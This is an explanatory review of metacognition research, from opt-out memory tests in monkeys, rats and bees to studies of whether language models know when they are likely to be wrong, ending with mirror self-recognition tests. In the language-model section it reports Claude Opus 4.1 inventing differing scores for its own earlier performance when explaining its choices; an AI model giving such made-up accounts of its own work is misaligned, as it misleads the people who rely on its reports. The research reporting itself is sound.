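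Robert Hampton tested the memory of two rhesus monkeys in 2001. A monkey saw a picture on a touchscreen and, after a delay, had to pick it out of four. On two thirds of the trials, it could decline the test before the four pictures appeared. A correct answer earned a peanut, a wrong answer earned nothing, and declining earned a less appealing food pellet. *Metacognition in animals* (Crystal and Foote, 2009) reproduces one monkey's results for delays of 12.5 to 200 seconds. That monkey declined more often after longer delays, and after the longest ones it was more accurate on tests it had chosen to take than on tests it was forced to take.

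Alastair Inman and Sara Shettleworth had proposed this comparison two years earlier. Suppose that, after a certain delay, a monkey remembers the picture half the time and otherwise guesses among the four. On forced tests it will score 62.5%, with 50% from memory and 12.5% from lucky guesses. If it declines at random, or only because the delay was long, the tests it chooses to take will be no easier than the others, so it will still score 62.5% on them. If it declines exactly when it has forgotten, it will score 100%. Higher accuracy on chosen tests therefore suggests that the monkey's decision depends on something that varies with its memory, and not just on the length of the delay.

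Hampton also included trials with no picture to remember. Foote (2010) reports in *Play It Again* that the monkeys declined these more often than normal trials from the first session, before they could have learned how such trials turned out.

Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal adapted the method for eight rats in 2007, as *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition* (Crystal, 2019) explains. A rat heard a noise lasting from 2 to 8 seconds, then pressed one lever for a short noise or another for a long one. Noises near the dividing line, about 4 seconds, were the hardest to classify. The rat could usually decline the test by poking its nose into a hole before the levers appeared. Three rats declined hard tests more often than easy ones, and their accuracy on hard tests fell further when they could not decline.

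The other five rats took the test about 98% of the time. Foote and Crystal thought these rats had not learned what the holes were for, but always answering was a sensible strategy, since a guess earned as much food on average as declining. We therefore cannot tell from their behaviour whether they knew when they were unsure.

Perry and Barron (2013), in *Honey bees selectively avoid difficult choices*, gave free-flying bees a visual version of this test. A bee had to choose between two targets according to their position above or below a bar. It got a reward for a correct choice and, as Discover reports, bitter quinine for a wrong one. It could also fly out through an exit and start a new trial. On some trials both targets were level with the bar, so there was no right answer. The bees left more often when the choice was difficult, and this raised their proportion of correct choices.

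In an earlier conference report, *Honey bees avoiding decisions*, Perry and Barron (2012) trained 33 bees, of which 23 learned the task. Ten of these learned to use the exit and kept returning, and four of the ten also used it on a new task. The main results come from these four bees. These results show what some bees can do, but they are a poor guide to bees in general because the four were selected for doing best.

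### Learning what to avoid

An animal could succeed in these tests by learning which stimuli to avoid. The blog post on the rats suggests that they sorted the noises into short, medium and long, and learned to decline after a medium one. This would also explain their lower accuracy on forced tests. A rat might sometimes hear a 3.6-second noise as short and answer correctly, and sometimes hear it as medium and decline. If it heard the noise as medium but had to answer, it could only guess. Comparing chosen and forced tests at the same difficulty therefore does not fully rule out this explanation.

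A better control is to change the task, because a rule about medium noises would not help an animal decide when to decline a question about pictures. Rhesus monkeys have used the option to decline in new tasks, although *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight* (Hampton, 2019) cautiously describes this transfer as at least weak. In another experiment, researchers disrupted a monkey's memory with magnetic stimulation of the brain. According to *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024), the monkey still declined appropriately, even though nothing in the pictures indicated that its memory would fail.

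A less obvious problem is that an animal may decline only because declining has brought rewards before. Smith and three colleagues built a model of such an animal in 2008. Each possible response has a strength, and the animal makes the strongest one. The response "short" is strongest for the shortest noise and weakens as the noise gets longer, while "long" does the reverse. Declining has the same low strength for every noise.

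In an example with eight noises numbered from shortest to longest, the strength of the response "short" starts at 1 and halves with each step, while the strength of declining stays at 0.2.

| Noise, as the rat hears it | "Short" | "Long" | Decline | Strongest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | Short |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.2 | Short |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.2 | Short |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.2 | Decline |

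The pattern is reversed for noises 5 to 8, so the rat declines after 5 and answers "long" after 6, 7 and 8. Suppose its hearing is imprecise, and it is equally likely to hear noise 4 as 3, 4 or 5. On forced tests it answers "short" after hearing 3 or 4 and "long" after hearing 5, so it is right 67% of the time. When it can decline, it answers only after hearing 3 and is always right. With noise 2, which it hears as 1, 2 or 3, it never declines and never makes a mistake. This imaginary rat shows both standard signs of metacognition without checking how sure it is.

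Crystal and Foote apply the same idea to Hampton's monkeys by replacing the noises with a memory that fades. When the memory is too weak to favour any picture, declining is the strongest response. The same is true when no picture was shown, so the model can explain those trials too.

Smith's team concluded that experimenters should stop rewarding animals for declining and make it harder for them to learn from feedback. In some experiments, monkeys completed several trials before receiving all their rewards and timeouts together, in a scrambled order. This made it hard for a monkey to learn that declining a particular stimulus led to better results than answering.

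Delayed feedback is a good control for that kind of learning, but Crystal argues that it does not rule out the 2008 model, which doesn't require the animal to learn when to decline. A slight general tendency to decline is enough, because the animal will decline whenever its tendencies to give the other responses are weaker.

In a thesis, Foote tried to avoid the problem by letting rats hear a noise again. If rats ask for a repeat when they are doing badly, they should be less accurate on hard noises after repeats they chose than after repeats they were forced to hear. They were, and Foote took this as evidence of metacognition. But when Foote and Crystal published a study using this method in 2012, they called the results mixed and said the study cast doubt on the earlier findings in rats.

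### Wavering and competing answers

Alternatively, the dolphin may have learned that pressing the third paddle worked out well when it wavered, and so have been responding to its own movements rather than to its uncertainty. Allritz, McEwen and Call (2021), in *Chimpanzees show subtle signs of uncertainty when choices are more difficult*, note that the dolphin often wavered just before it used this paddle. A rhesus monkey named Murph similarly moved his joystick back and forth more on trials he went on to decline. In their own experiment, three chimpanzees that had learned the order of five pictures wavered more between pictures on harder pairs, although they had no option to decline.

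In Hampton's procedure, the monkey must decide whether to take the test before it sees the possible answers, so it cannot rely on wavering between them. Some apes have done poorly when they had to decide beforehand. Only one orangutan in one experiment and one gorilla in another avoided tests appropriately.

Excluding hesitation altogether may hold animals to a higher standard than people. In an analysis of 4,089 people, those who took longer to answer tended to be less confident, and other experiments suggest that people use their own hesitation to judge how sure they are. Allritz and colleagues therefore see a case for counting it as metacognition when an animal responds sensibly to its own wavering. That seems fair if the animal treats wavering as a sign that it may be wrong, but a trained habit of pressing a certain paddle after wavering would not be enough.

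When the possible answers and the option to decline appear together, they also compete for the animal's attention. An animal that has forgotten the picture may be only weakly drawn to any of the answers and decline by default. This problem, too, is avoided if the animal decides whether to decline before the answers appear, or if it bets on its answer after giving it.

In 2007, Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace had rhesus monkeys bet on their own answers. The monkeys saw six pictures and then had to find one of them among nine. After answering, they touched one of two symbols. The risky symbol brought a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, while the safe symbol brought a small reward either way. The monkeys chose the risky symbol more often after correct answers than after errors.

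Subias and colleagues describe evidence against the idea that monkeys bet low because they notice that they answered slowly. In one experiment, the monkeys did not use their response times to judge their confidence unless the researchers disrupted activity in part of the frontal cortex.

In a more natural kind of bet, chimpanzees answered on a computer and then had to walk to another place to collect any reward before finding out whether they were right. If they arrived too late, they lost the reward. They set off more often after correct answers.

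### What would count as metacognition?

Smith and his colleagues think the better-controlled experiments show metacognition in some animals, even though they built the model that undermined many of the earlier experiments. They have replied to critics by looking for flaws in particular associative models.

The psychologist Mike Le Pelley used basic principles of associative learning to build a more general model. It reproduces the results from Hampton's monkeys, Foote and Crystal's rats, and a 2010 study by Smith's group that used delayed feedback. Crystal argues that flaws in the details of these models are beside the point, because the models are only meant to show that the results can be explained without metacognition. He would like researchers to build an equally explicit model of metacognition and then look for experiments in which the two kinds of model predict different results.

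The philosopher Peter Carruthers objects to calling an animal metacognitive even if it really is responding to uncertainty. In his view, metacognition requires thoughts about one's own thoughts. An uncertain monkey could decline a test because the test seems risky or makes it anxious, without having the thought that it is uncertain or has forgotten something.

Hampton distinguishes public signals, such as a long delay or a wavering hand, from private ones that only the animal can detect, such as the strength of a memory. He is interested in the private kind, as when a monkey declines a test because its memory is weak. Crystal and Foote would not count this as metacognition, because in their model the monkey declines whenever its tendency to decline is stronger than its memory, and no second process assesses the memory.

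Hampton and his critics could therefore agree about everything that happens in the monkey's head and still disagree about whether to call it metacognition. If metacognition means monitoring one's own knowledge and using the result to guide behaviour, a monkey that uses the strength of its memory in this way has a simple form of it, even if it lacks the thoughts Carruthers requires.

There is some evidence that a separate process does the monitoring. When rhesus monkeys had to do a second task at the same time, their use of the option to decline suffered more than their answers did. Subias and colleagues report that temporarily deactivating parts of the frontal cortex impaired monkeys' judgements of their memories but not the memories themselves. Monkeys were also more confident with high-contrast pictures, although they did not remember them any better. A model with one set of competing responses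 does not readily explain why these changes affected confidence and accuracy differently. No comparable evidence settles the question for rats or bees, and Perry and Barron leave open whether association could explain their results.

### Capuchins that would rather guess

Tufted capuchins have seemed much less metacognitive than rhesus monkeys. Michael Beran and colleagues trained capuchins to judge whether a box on a screen contained sparse or dense dots. In one version, the monkeys could also classify a box as intermediate, which they did well. In another, they could respond "uncertain" instead, but they rarely did, even when wrong answers brought penalties, whereas rhesus monkeys use this response readily.

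Subias and colleagues take this as a sign that rhesus monkeys do not treat "uncertain" as just another category, since capuchins could learn a middle category but still did not decline. But the two responses also differed in reward. A correct "intermediate" response brought food, while "uncertain" never did, and a guess between sparse and dense would be right about half the time. Capuchins tolerate risk unusually well, so they may have known they were unsure and guessed anyway.

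An experimenter can make guessing less attractive by changing the rewards and penalties or by adding possible answers. When Beran and colleagues later changed the reward conditions, capuchins used the uncertain response more on questions they were less likely to get right. They still used it fairly rarely, but part of the apparent difference in self-knowledge was evidently a difference in willingness to gamble.

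Risk does not explain all of the capuchins' failures. In other experiments, where they could look into tubes to find out which one held food, they often looked even when the tubes were transparent. When looking took more effort, great apes and macaques cut back mainly on unnecessary looks, whereas capuchins looked less whether or not they already knew where the food was. However, capuchins succeeded, though less precisely than chimpanzees, when they had to go to another place to collect a reward before learning whether they were right.

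### When knowing your chances is worth the cost

An animal gains from judging its own chance of success only if that chance varies enough to change what it should do. Watson (2024) explored this with a simulation in *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?* Each individual decides 100 times whether to attempt a task or decline it. Declining always earns 1 point, while attempting earns a reward R for success and nothing for failure. R ranges from 1.5 to 4, and the chance of success varies from one decision to the next.

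Individuals inherit two traits. Metacognition, M, runs from 0 to 1 and determines how accurately they estimate their chance of success. The estimate varies randomly around the true chance with a standard deviation of 1 − M. Bias, B, runs from −1 to 1 and makes them more or less inclined to try whatever the estimate. An individual attempts the task if

(estimated chance + B) × R > 1

After 100 decisions, the simulation subtracts up to 20 points for metacognition. Individuals with more points leave more offspring, whose traits differ slightly from their parent's.

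Suppose R is 2 and the chance of success is always 50%. Trying and declining both earn an average of 1 point, so knowing the odds doesn't help. If the chance is instead 90% half the time and 10% the other half, an individual that always tries still earns about 100 points in a lifetime. One that tries only when the odds are good averages 1.8 points when it tries and gets 1 when it declines, for a total of about 140, so knowing the odds is easily worth giving up 20 points.

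High metacognition evolved when the chance of success varied widely. It evolved most strongly when the task was usually difficult but the reward was large, because individuals could then wait for the rare occasions when success was likely. When difficulty hardly varied, a simple bias towards trying or declining was enough.

Watson assumes that the opt-out test measures metacognition, so his simulation cannot settle the dispute with Le Pelley. He also notes that the results would probably be the same if individuals estimated the size of the reward instead of their own chance of success, which would be much less clearly metacognition.

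The model may explain why capuchins prefer to guess. When the task was easy and the reward large, individuals evolved moderate metacognition and a bias towards trying. Selection for metacognition was weak then, because individuals with little of it and a strong bias did about as well as those with more of it and a weaker bias. If capuchins evolved where most attempts to get food succeeded, they might have some ability to judge their chances and still prefer to guess. Testing this would require measuring how often capuchins succeed at foraging in the wild and comparing them with rhesus monkeys.

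## Uncertainty in language models: declining, delegating and changing an answer

A capuchin may guess because it feels sure or because it likes taking risks, and researchers can't ask it which. They can ask a language model how confident it is, and it will reply with a percentage, but this is weak evidence that the model can judge its own uncertainty. It could have learned from its training text which questions people find hard, and so give a sensible rating without drawing on anything specific to itself.

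Models' predictions of their own behaviour seem generic in this way. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user disagreed, then measured how often the models did so. The average correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behaviour just as well, at 0.28. The newest models in the study, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were no better than smaller ones at identifying their own tendencies.

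Models' ratings of their own factual knowledge can be just as uninformative. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), before trying to answer a question, models rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to know the answer. These ratings predicted success no better than chance. Measures computed from the models' internal activity and probabilities predicted success better.

A model's confidence may be accurate on average without helping it decide which questions to decline. Suppose a model gets 70% of questions right and always reports 70% confidence. Its confidence is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right, but it has no sensitivity, because it is the same for right and wrong answers. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) explain this distinction in their review, *Metacognition in LLMs*, and report that researchers still disagree about whether language models have metacognition.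 One way to investigate this is to study what a model does when it can decline a question, as researchers do with monkeys.

### Passing a question to a teammate

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted the opt-out test into the Delegate Game. The model receives a record of 50 earlier questions that gives its own answers and shows whether its teammate got each one right. It can then answer each new question or pass it to the teammate. The aim is for the team to get as many right as possible.

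The teammate takes the place of the small, certain reward in an animal test, so the model should answer only when it is more likely to be right than its teammate. If the model chooses well, the team can score higher than either member would alone. Suppose the model knows the answers to half the questions and would get the rest wrong, while the teammate has a 50% chance of being right on every question. The team scores 50% if the model always answers or always passes, but 75% if it answers only the questions it knows.

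Ackerman tested 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The questions covered difficult science and obscure facts, in multiple-choice and short-answer form. Each model had already answered the same questions alone, so Ackerman could check whether it handed its teammate the ones it had got wrong.

A model could also do well by passing on questions that merely look hard. Ackerman therefore recorded each question's length, share of non-letter characters, subject, and either a human rating of its difficulty or the type of answer it called for. Models that return token probabilities also had to estimate what percentage of college-educated people would know the answer. Ackerman then used a partial correlation to measure how well a model's earlier success predicted its decisions after allowing for all these cues.

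The highest partial correlation for any model on any of the four question sets was 0.3, so earlier success explained at most about 9% (0.3 squared) of the remaining variation. Many models had statistically significant results, but few did on all four sets.

Earlier success is a crude measure of confidence, because a lucky guess counts as knowledge. A finer measure is the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, which is zero when all the probability is on one answer and highest when it is spread evenly. On multiple-choice questions, the partial correlation between entropy and the decision to pass reached nearly 0.5. This is better evidence that some models use a signal related to their own uncertainty, though much else also affects their decisions.

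Some of the other influences were misleading. Several models were more likely to pass on factual questions with numerical answers, although they had done better than average on these. Models also changed their earlier answers on nearly 30% of the questions they chose to answer, so their confidence may have changed as well.

Like the capuchins, some models rarely declined, whatever their chances of being right. OpenAI's models nearly always leaned towards answering, and some models seldom passed even when the record showed that their teammate was always right. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) reports the opposite habit, with models asking for help even when this is certain to lower their score. A model's overall rate of declining is therefore a poor measure of its self-knowledge. In Ackerman's game, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's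 score above both its own and its teammate's, by 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones.

As in the monkey experiments, the possible answers may compete with the option to decline. To address this, Ackerman also ran a version in which the model first chose between answering and passing, and saw the question again only if it chose to answer. The effect was smaller but generally remained.

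The game also worked better than asking the models how confident they were. Their decisions in the game depended less on surface cues than their stated confidence did and, in most cases, more on entropy. Models' explanations can be unreliable too. When the prompt allowed Claude Opus 4.1 to explain its choices, it sometimes invented a score for itself on the earlier questions, giving 22% in one reply and 64% in another.

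### Avoiding an answer it cannot see

A person can be sure they know a word without being able to recall it. Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, therefore examines whether a model can tell which answer it would give. Ackerman shows the model a question it has answered before, but not its answer, then tells it that the answer was wrong, whether or not this is true, and asks for a different one. Since the model has no memory of the earlier conversation, it can reliably avoid the old answer only by working out what it would have said.

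Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version in which the prompt says that the answer was lost in transmission. The score is the extra rate of change as a share of the greatest possible increase:

score = (change rate in the game − neutral change rate) / (1 − neutral change rate)

If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 60% in the game, its score is (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5. The best models scored about 0.5.

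A model could also change its answers without knowing what it had said before. One that picked at random from four options would change 75% of the time. It could instead choose an option that seemed implausible, or somehow make its choices more erratic. Ackerman looked for signs of each strategy in 12 models that return token probabilities:

- A model choosing at random should do no better than chance on the questions it originally got wrong.
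- A model choosing implausible options should not favour the answer it had ranked second.
- A model adding noise should spread its probability more evenly than before.

GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed their answers more than in the neutral version, and none of these strategies explained the difference on either multiple-choice set. The same was true of a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but only on the science questions. Other models did best in the Delegate Game, which suggests that judging whether one knows an answer and anticipating that answer are separate abilities.

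Every model was more likely to change answers it had been unsure of. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models imagined themselves answering, because a model should find it easiest to predict its answer, and so to avoid it, when it is very confident. The prompt may have made the most likely answer less likely, allowing a close second to replace it. A confident model may also have had reason to distrust the prompt, which was sometimes wrong. Telling models the truth on every trial would remove that reason.

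### Four phases of declining

Ackerman's games show that confidence and decisions are correlated. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tried to show that confidence affects decisions. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 four-option factual questions. They dropped Llama 3.1 70B because it declined only 4% of the questions.

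In Phase 1 the models had to answer. The researchers measured a model's confidence as the probability of its chosen answer, rescaled using 1,000 other questions to match accuracy more closely. They also asked each model to rate its answer in words.

Phase 2 added a fifth option, to abstain, which GPT-4o chose for 56.6% of the questions. Its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% in Phase 1, when it had to answer every question. It gave 229 fewer wrong answers but also 337 fewer right ones. Whether this was a good trade depends on how bad a mistake is, which the prompt did not quantify.

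Confidence in Phase 1 predicted abstention in Phase 2 much better than the difficulty of the question did, or how easily a search could find relevant information. Using confidence alone, the fitted rule for GPT-4o was

probability of abstaining = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = 2.746 − 4.871 × confidence

At a confidence of 0.8, x is about −1.15 and the model abstains 24% of the time. At a confidence of 0.4, x is about 0.80 and it abstains 69% of the time. The model is equally likely to answer or abstain when x is zero, at a confidence of about 0.56. Kumaran and colleagues give a higher break-even point, 0.77, from a version that includes other information about the question.

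Phase 4 gave the models an explicit rule, to answer only if they were more than a certain percentage confident. The researchers varied this threshold from 0 to 100. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

break-even threshold = −97.6 + 1.80 × confidence in percent

At 80% confidence, this gives a break-even threshold of −97.6 + 144, or about 46%. A model following the instruction exactly would have kept answering until the threshold reached 80%. GPT-4o was more cautious, and would have abstained about 61% of the time at a threshold of 60%. The break-even thresholds for Gemma and DeepSeek were about 54% and 76%. But the 80% is the researchers' rescaled estimate, not a number the model output, so part of the gap may come from how they measured confidence.

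Gemma hardly abstained with the prompt used for the other models. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of that prompt and chose the one that made Gemma abstain most at the highest threshold. The new wording probably removed an auxiliary demand, since Gemma could evidently follow the rule once the prompt was rephrased. It also means the result describes Gemma under a favourable prompt.

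### Changing confidence inside the model

Phase 3, the causal experiment, required access to the network's internal activity, so the researchers used only Gemma. They took 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which this preference was slight. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the two groups did not differ in accuracy. The researchers subtracted the average activity for the slight-preference group from the average for the strong-preference group. They could then add the resulting pattern to the network's activity to raise Gemma's confidence, or subtract it to lower confidence, a technique called activation steering.

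On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained about 28% of the time without steering. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. As Gemma answered more questions, its accuracy on those it answered fell slightly, from 59.2% to 53.7%.

This is good evidence that the pattern affects abstention, but the pattern may not be a pure measure of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues chose the 50 questions by subtracting the probability of abstaining from the probability of the best answer. The pattern could therefore consist partly of an inclination to abstain, and adding more of that inclination would change abstention almost by definition. Their analysis attributes 67% of the effect to probability moving from abstention to the real answers, but it has the same weakness, because the probability of abstaining is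 closely tied to the choice. They built the pattern in Phase 2 so that it would come from the situation where they would use it, but a pattern built from Phase 1, before abstaining was possible, would be a stricter test.

A signal can also control a decision without being accurate. *Nudgeability* (2026) inserted a sentence into the reasoning of models that could either answer or delegate to a tool. On one set of questions, Qwen3-32B delegated 8.2% of the time after a neutral sentence and 45.2% after a sentence expressing doubt. Inserted doubt can apparently affect a model's decision much as its own doubt does. The paper found that such shifts in delegation did not correspond to how competent the models were.

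### A warning about unanswerable questions

The prompt in Phases 2 and 3 told the models that "some questions may have NO correct answer among the options", although every question had one. It also advised them to abstain if they saw no clearly correct answer, adding that it was better to be safe than sorry.

Because of this, a model that abstained might have been unsure of the answer or might have concluded that all four options were wrong, whereas a monkey that declines a memory test has no reason to think the right picture is missing. Low confidence would predict abstention in either case, because a model with no strong favourite has some reason to suspect that the right answer is absent. The advice to be safe also makes the 56.6% a poor estimate of how often GPT-4o would decline without it.

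In Phase 4, the researchers left out the warning and asked the models to judge the probability that their own answer was correct. Confidence in Phase 1 still strongly predicted which questions the models declined, so the link between confidence and declining does not depend on the warning. The steering result might depend on it, because the researchers ran that experiment only with the Phase 2 prompt. Repeating the experiment with the Phase 4 prompt would show whether steering changes Gemma's judgement of its own answer or its judgement of the options.

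### Comparing models with one another

A model that declines exactly the questions it would get wrong may know its own limits, or it may know what language models in general find hard. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tried to separate these possibilities with 20 models, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked the models to state, yes or no, whether they could answer questions from six sets covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming.

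The researchers compared the models in pairs. If one model reports that it can answer a question and another reports that it can't, the first should be more likely to answer correctly. They measured this on a scale where 0 means that differences in confidence are unrelated to differences in performance. The average was 0.037 on the general-knowledge questions and 0.025 on one of the mathematics sets. Most of this small effect came from pairs in which one model was better overall, and the effect disappeared between models of similar ability.

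On the general-knowledge questions, the models largely agreed about which questions were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. This shared sense of difficulty had a correlation of 0.591 with how well the models did. The researchers then removed the questions on which nearly all the models agreed, keeping only those that 10% to 90% of the models got right and 10% to 90% were confident about. The correlation fell to 0.230. It also fell on most of the other question sets, often to nearly zero, so the models' confidence was least useful on the questions where they differed.

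In an apparent exception, differences in confidence on one mathematics set predicted differences in performance even between models of similar ability, but the effect came mainly from comparing reasoning models with others. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it first and then reported whether they had succeeded. Moran and Whiting do not count this as the self-knowledge they are looking for, which they define as judging an ability without using it. By the broader definition of metacognition applied to the monkeys, trying a problem before deciding whether to submit an answer is a good method, though it doesn't show that the model knew beforehand whether it could solve the problem.

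The models' reasoning also contained information that was missing from their final judgements. A simple program counted features such as hedging words and phrases like "wait" in the text a model wrote before saying yes or no. On three of the six sets, the program predicted whether the model would be right better than the model's yes or no answers did, even when the researchers asked 20 times and used the proportion of yeses. Moran and Whiting asked only for yes or no, so their main results may not show finer differences in confidence.

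### Why the studies can all be right

| Study | Models | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Ackerman | 17 models from 2024 and 2025 | A model's decision to pass a question, with its own earlier accuracy and probabilities |
| Kumaran and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, with steering in Gemma only | A model's decision to abstain, with its own earlier confidence |
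| Moran and Whiting | 20 models, up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Differences between models in stated confidence, with differences in accuracy |

Two models might both know every capital city and no obscure prizewinners. One is also good at chemistry and the other at music, but each is equally confident about both subjects. Both would do well in an opt-out test on capitals and prizewinners, because they would decline the questions they couldn't answer. But comparing their confidence in chemistry and music would not show which model was good at chemistry. A model's decisions can therefore follow its chances of being right, as the opt-out test measures, even if the model doesn't know what sets it apart from other models, which is what the confidence comparison measures.

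The studies also measure confidence differently. Ackerman and Kumaran's team relied mainly on token probabilities, while Moran and Whiting used the confidence the models stated. In Kumaran's study, stated confidence distinguished right from wrong answers less well than token probabilities did, but it still helped to predict abstention after the researchers controlled for those probabilities. A model may therefore act on something like doubt that is a fairly poor guide to whether its answer is wrong.

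Moran and Whiting hold models to a higher standard than animals usually face. Researchers don't usually test whether a monkey's decision to decline predicts its own memory better than it predicts another monkey's. It would therefore be unfair to conclude from these results that models lack a capacity that monkeys have shown on an easier test. But the higher standard is right for deciding which of several models should answer a question. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models that interpret images. The models' answer probabilities contained some information specific to each model, but other models' results were a much better guide to which tasks a model should hand over.

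Researchers therefore need to control for more than surface difficulty. Ackerman controlled for a question's visible features and its estimated difficulty for people, but not for how often other models got it right. Adding that control to the Delegate Game would show how much of the remaining correlation was particular to each model.

### Training a model to predict its accuracy

If models have little useful knowledge of their own limits, developers could try to teach it. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small models to predict how well they would do on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic before answering them. The models all had downloadable weights and included versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral. Each model's accuracy on a question was the probability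 it gave to the correct option.

Before training, the models' stated confidence correlated only weakly with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training set. Part of this increase may come from the researchers' switch from asking for a number in words to reading the prediction directly from the network's internal activity.

The trained models had learned to track two different things, accuracy and consistency. Consistency measures how strongly a model favours one answer, whether or not it is correct:

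consistency = 1 − entropy / log(number of options)

Suppose a model assigns 97% probability to a wrong answer and 1% to each of the other three options. Its accuracy is 0.01, but its consistency is about 0.88. A prediction based on consistency would badly overestimate its chance of answering correctly.

Predictions tended to correlate more strongly with accuracy on questions similar to the training data, and with consistency on less similar questions. For example, after Qwen3.5-9B was trained on arithmetic, its predictions on similar problems had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. After it was trained on medicine, its predictions on different medical topics had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency.

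Yax and colleagues compare tracking consistency to first-person knowledge, since the network uses information about its own answers. They compare tracking accuracy to third-person knowledge, because an observer could also learn from past results that a model is good at arithmetic. This fits Moran and Whiting's distinction well. The ability that generalised to new subjects was detecting hesitation, which does not help with errors that a model makes confidently.

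It is also unclear whether the trained models were monitoring themselves. The training added a component that predicted accuracy, but the network could not answer questions while that component was in use. The researchers took the answers from the original model, so in effect a modified copy was judging the original. Blandfort and Pawar found a related problem when they trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. The training improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour, so a model's predictions partly described how it had behaved before the training.

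A model's confident errors may be impossible to detect from its internal activity, because it may be as confident in a falsehood learned from its training text as in a truth. Yax and colleagues suggest that people have a similar limit. They cite a 2021 experiment by Baptiste Caziot and Pascal Mamassian in which people's confidence in what they had seen depended more on how consistent their judgements were than on how accurate they were.

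## Self-recognition in animals: mirrors, parasites and scent

A monkey that declines a hard question may be using information about its own memory, but it could do this without recognising itself as an individual. Researchers usually test self-recognition with a mirror, a method that the American psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced in 1970. *Snakes Elaphe Radiata May Acquire Awareness of Their Body Limits* describes how he put spots of paint on one eyebrow and the opposite ear of lightly anaesthetised chimpanzees. After waking, the chimpanzees touched these places no more than other parts of their bodies, but they began to touch the paint when they saw themselves in a mirror.

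A mark test checks whether an animal uses a mirror to find and investigate a mark on its own body. The anaesthetic kept Gallup's chimpanzees from noticing him apply the paint, and their behaviour without the mirror suggested that they could not feel the paint. He also marked two chimpanzees that had no experience with mirrors. Neither inspected its marks during 30 minutes in front of a mirror, so seeing a chimpanzee with a painted face was apparently not enough to make them touch their own faces.

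Animals that pass the mirror test usually go through three stages first. They treat the reflection as another animal, then make unusual, repeated movements in front of the mirror, and finally seem to use it to look at themselves. Researchers call the second stage contingency testing, because the animal may be checking whether the reflection moves when it does.

People often describe passing the mirror test as evidence of self-awareness, a term that can mean at least three things. An animal may tell its own signals, such as its scent, from those of others, an ability researchers have also looked for in language models. It may recognise its own image, treating what it sees as information about its own body. Or it may have a concept of itself as an individual it can think about. Gallup's chimpanzees used a mirror to find marks on their own faces, which is good evidence of the second ability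 but does not establish the third.

### Why an animal may fail

Most species tested fail the mirror test. In *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, the primatologist Frans de Waal (2019) lists several possible reasons besides a lack of self-recognition. A visual test may not suit an animal that relies on smell. Some animals avoid looking at the "other" animal in the mirror, and some may not care about paint on their bodies. Animals without hands, trunks or flexible necks have trouble investigating a mark.

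Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025) report in *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* that gorillas failed the mirror test in many studies, but Koko, a gorilla raised by people, passed. One explanation is that gorillas normally avoid looking at each other's faces, a social rule Koko had never learned.

Even in species that can pass the mirror test, many animals may fail because they do not care about the mark. Only about 40% of 97 chimpanzees tested have passed, and it would be strange to conclude that the rest have a different kind of mind. One team marked marmosets with chocolate cream to give them a reason to care, but the marmosets tried to eat it off the mirror. Their failure is more informative than most because they evidently saw the mark and wanted it, although they had never practised eating chocolate off their own bodies.

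### A mark that looks like a parasite

The cleaner wrasse is a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish, so it spends its days looking for small dark spots on skin. Like many fish, it scrapes itself against hard surfaces to remove irritants. Kohda, Hotta and colleagues (2019), in *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, designed a mark test around these habits. They injected a brown mark resembling a parasite under the skin of the throat, where the fish could see it only in a mirror. Three of four fish then scraped their throats. They did not scrape them without a mirror or after an injection of transparent material. A fish that only wanted to eat the parasite should have bitten the mirror, which would have counted as a failure.

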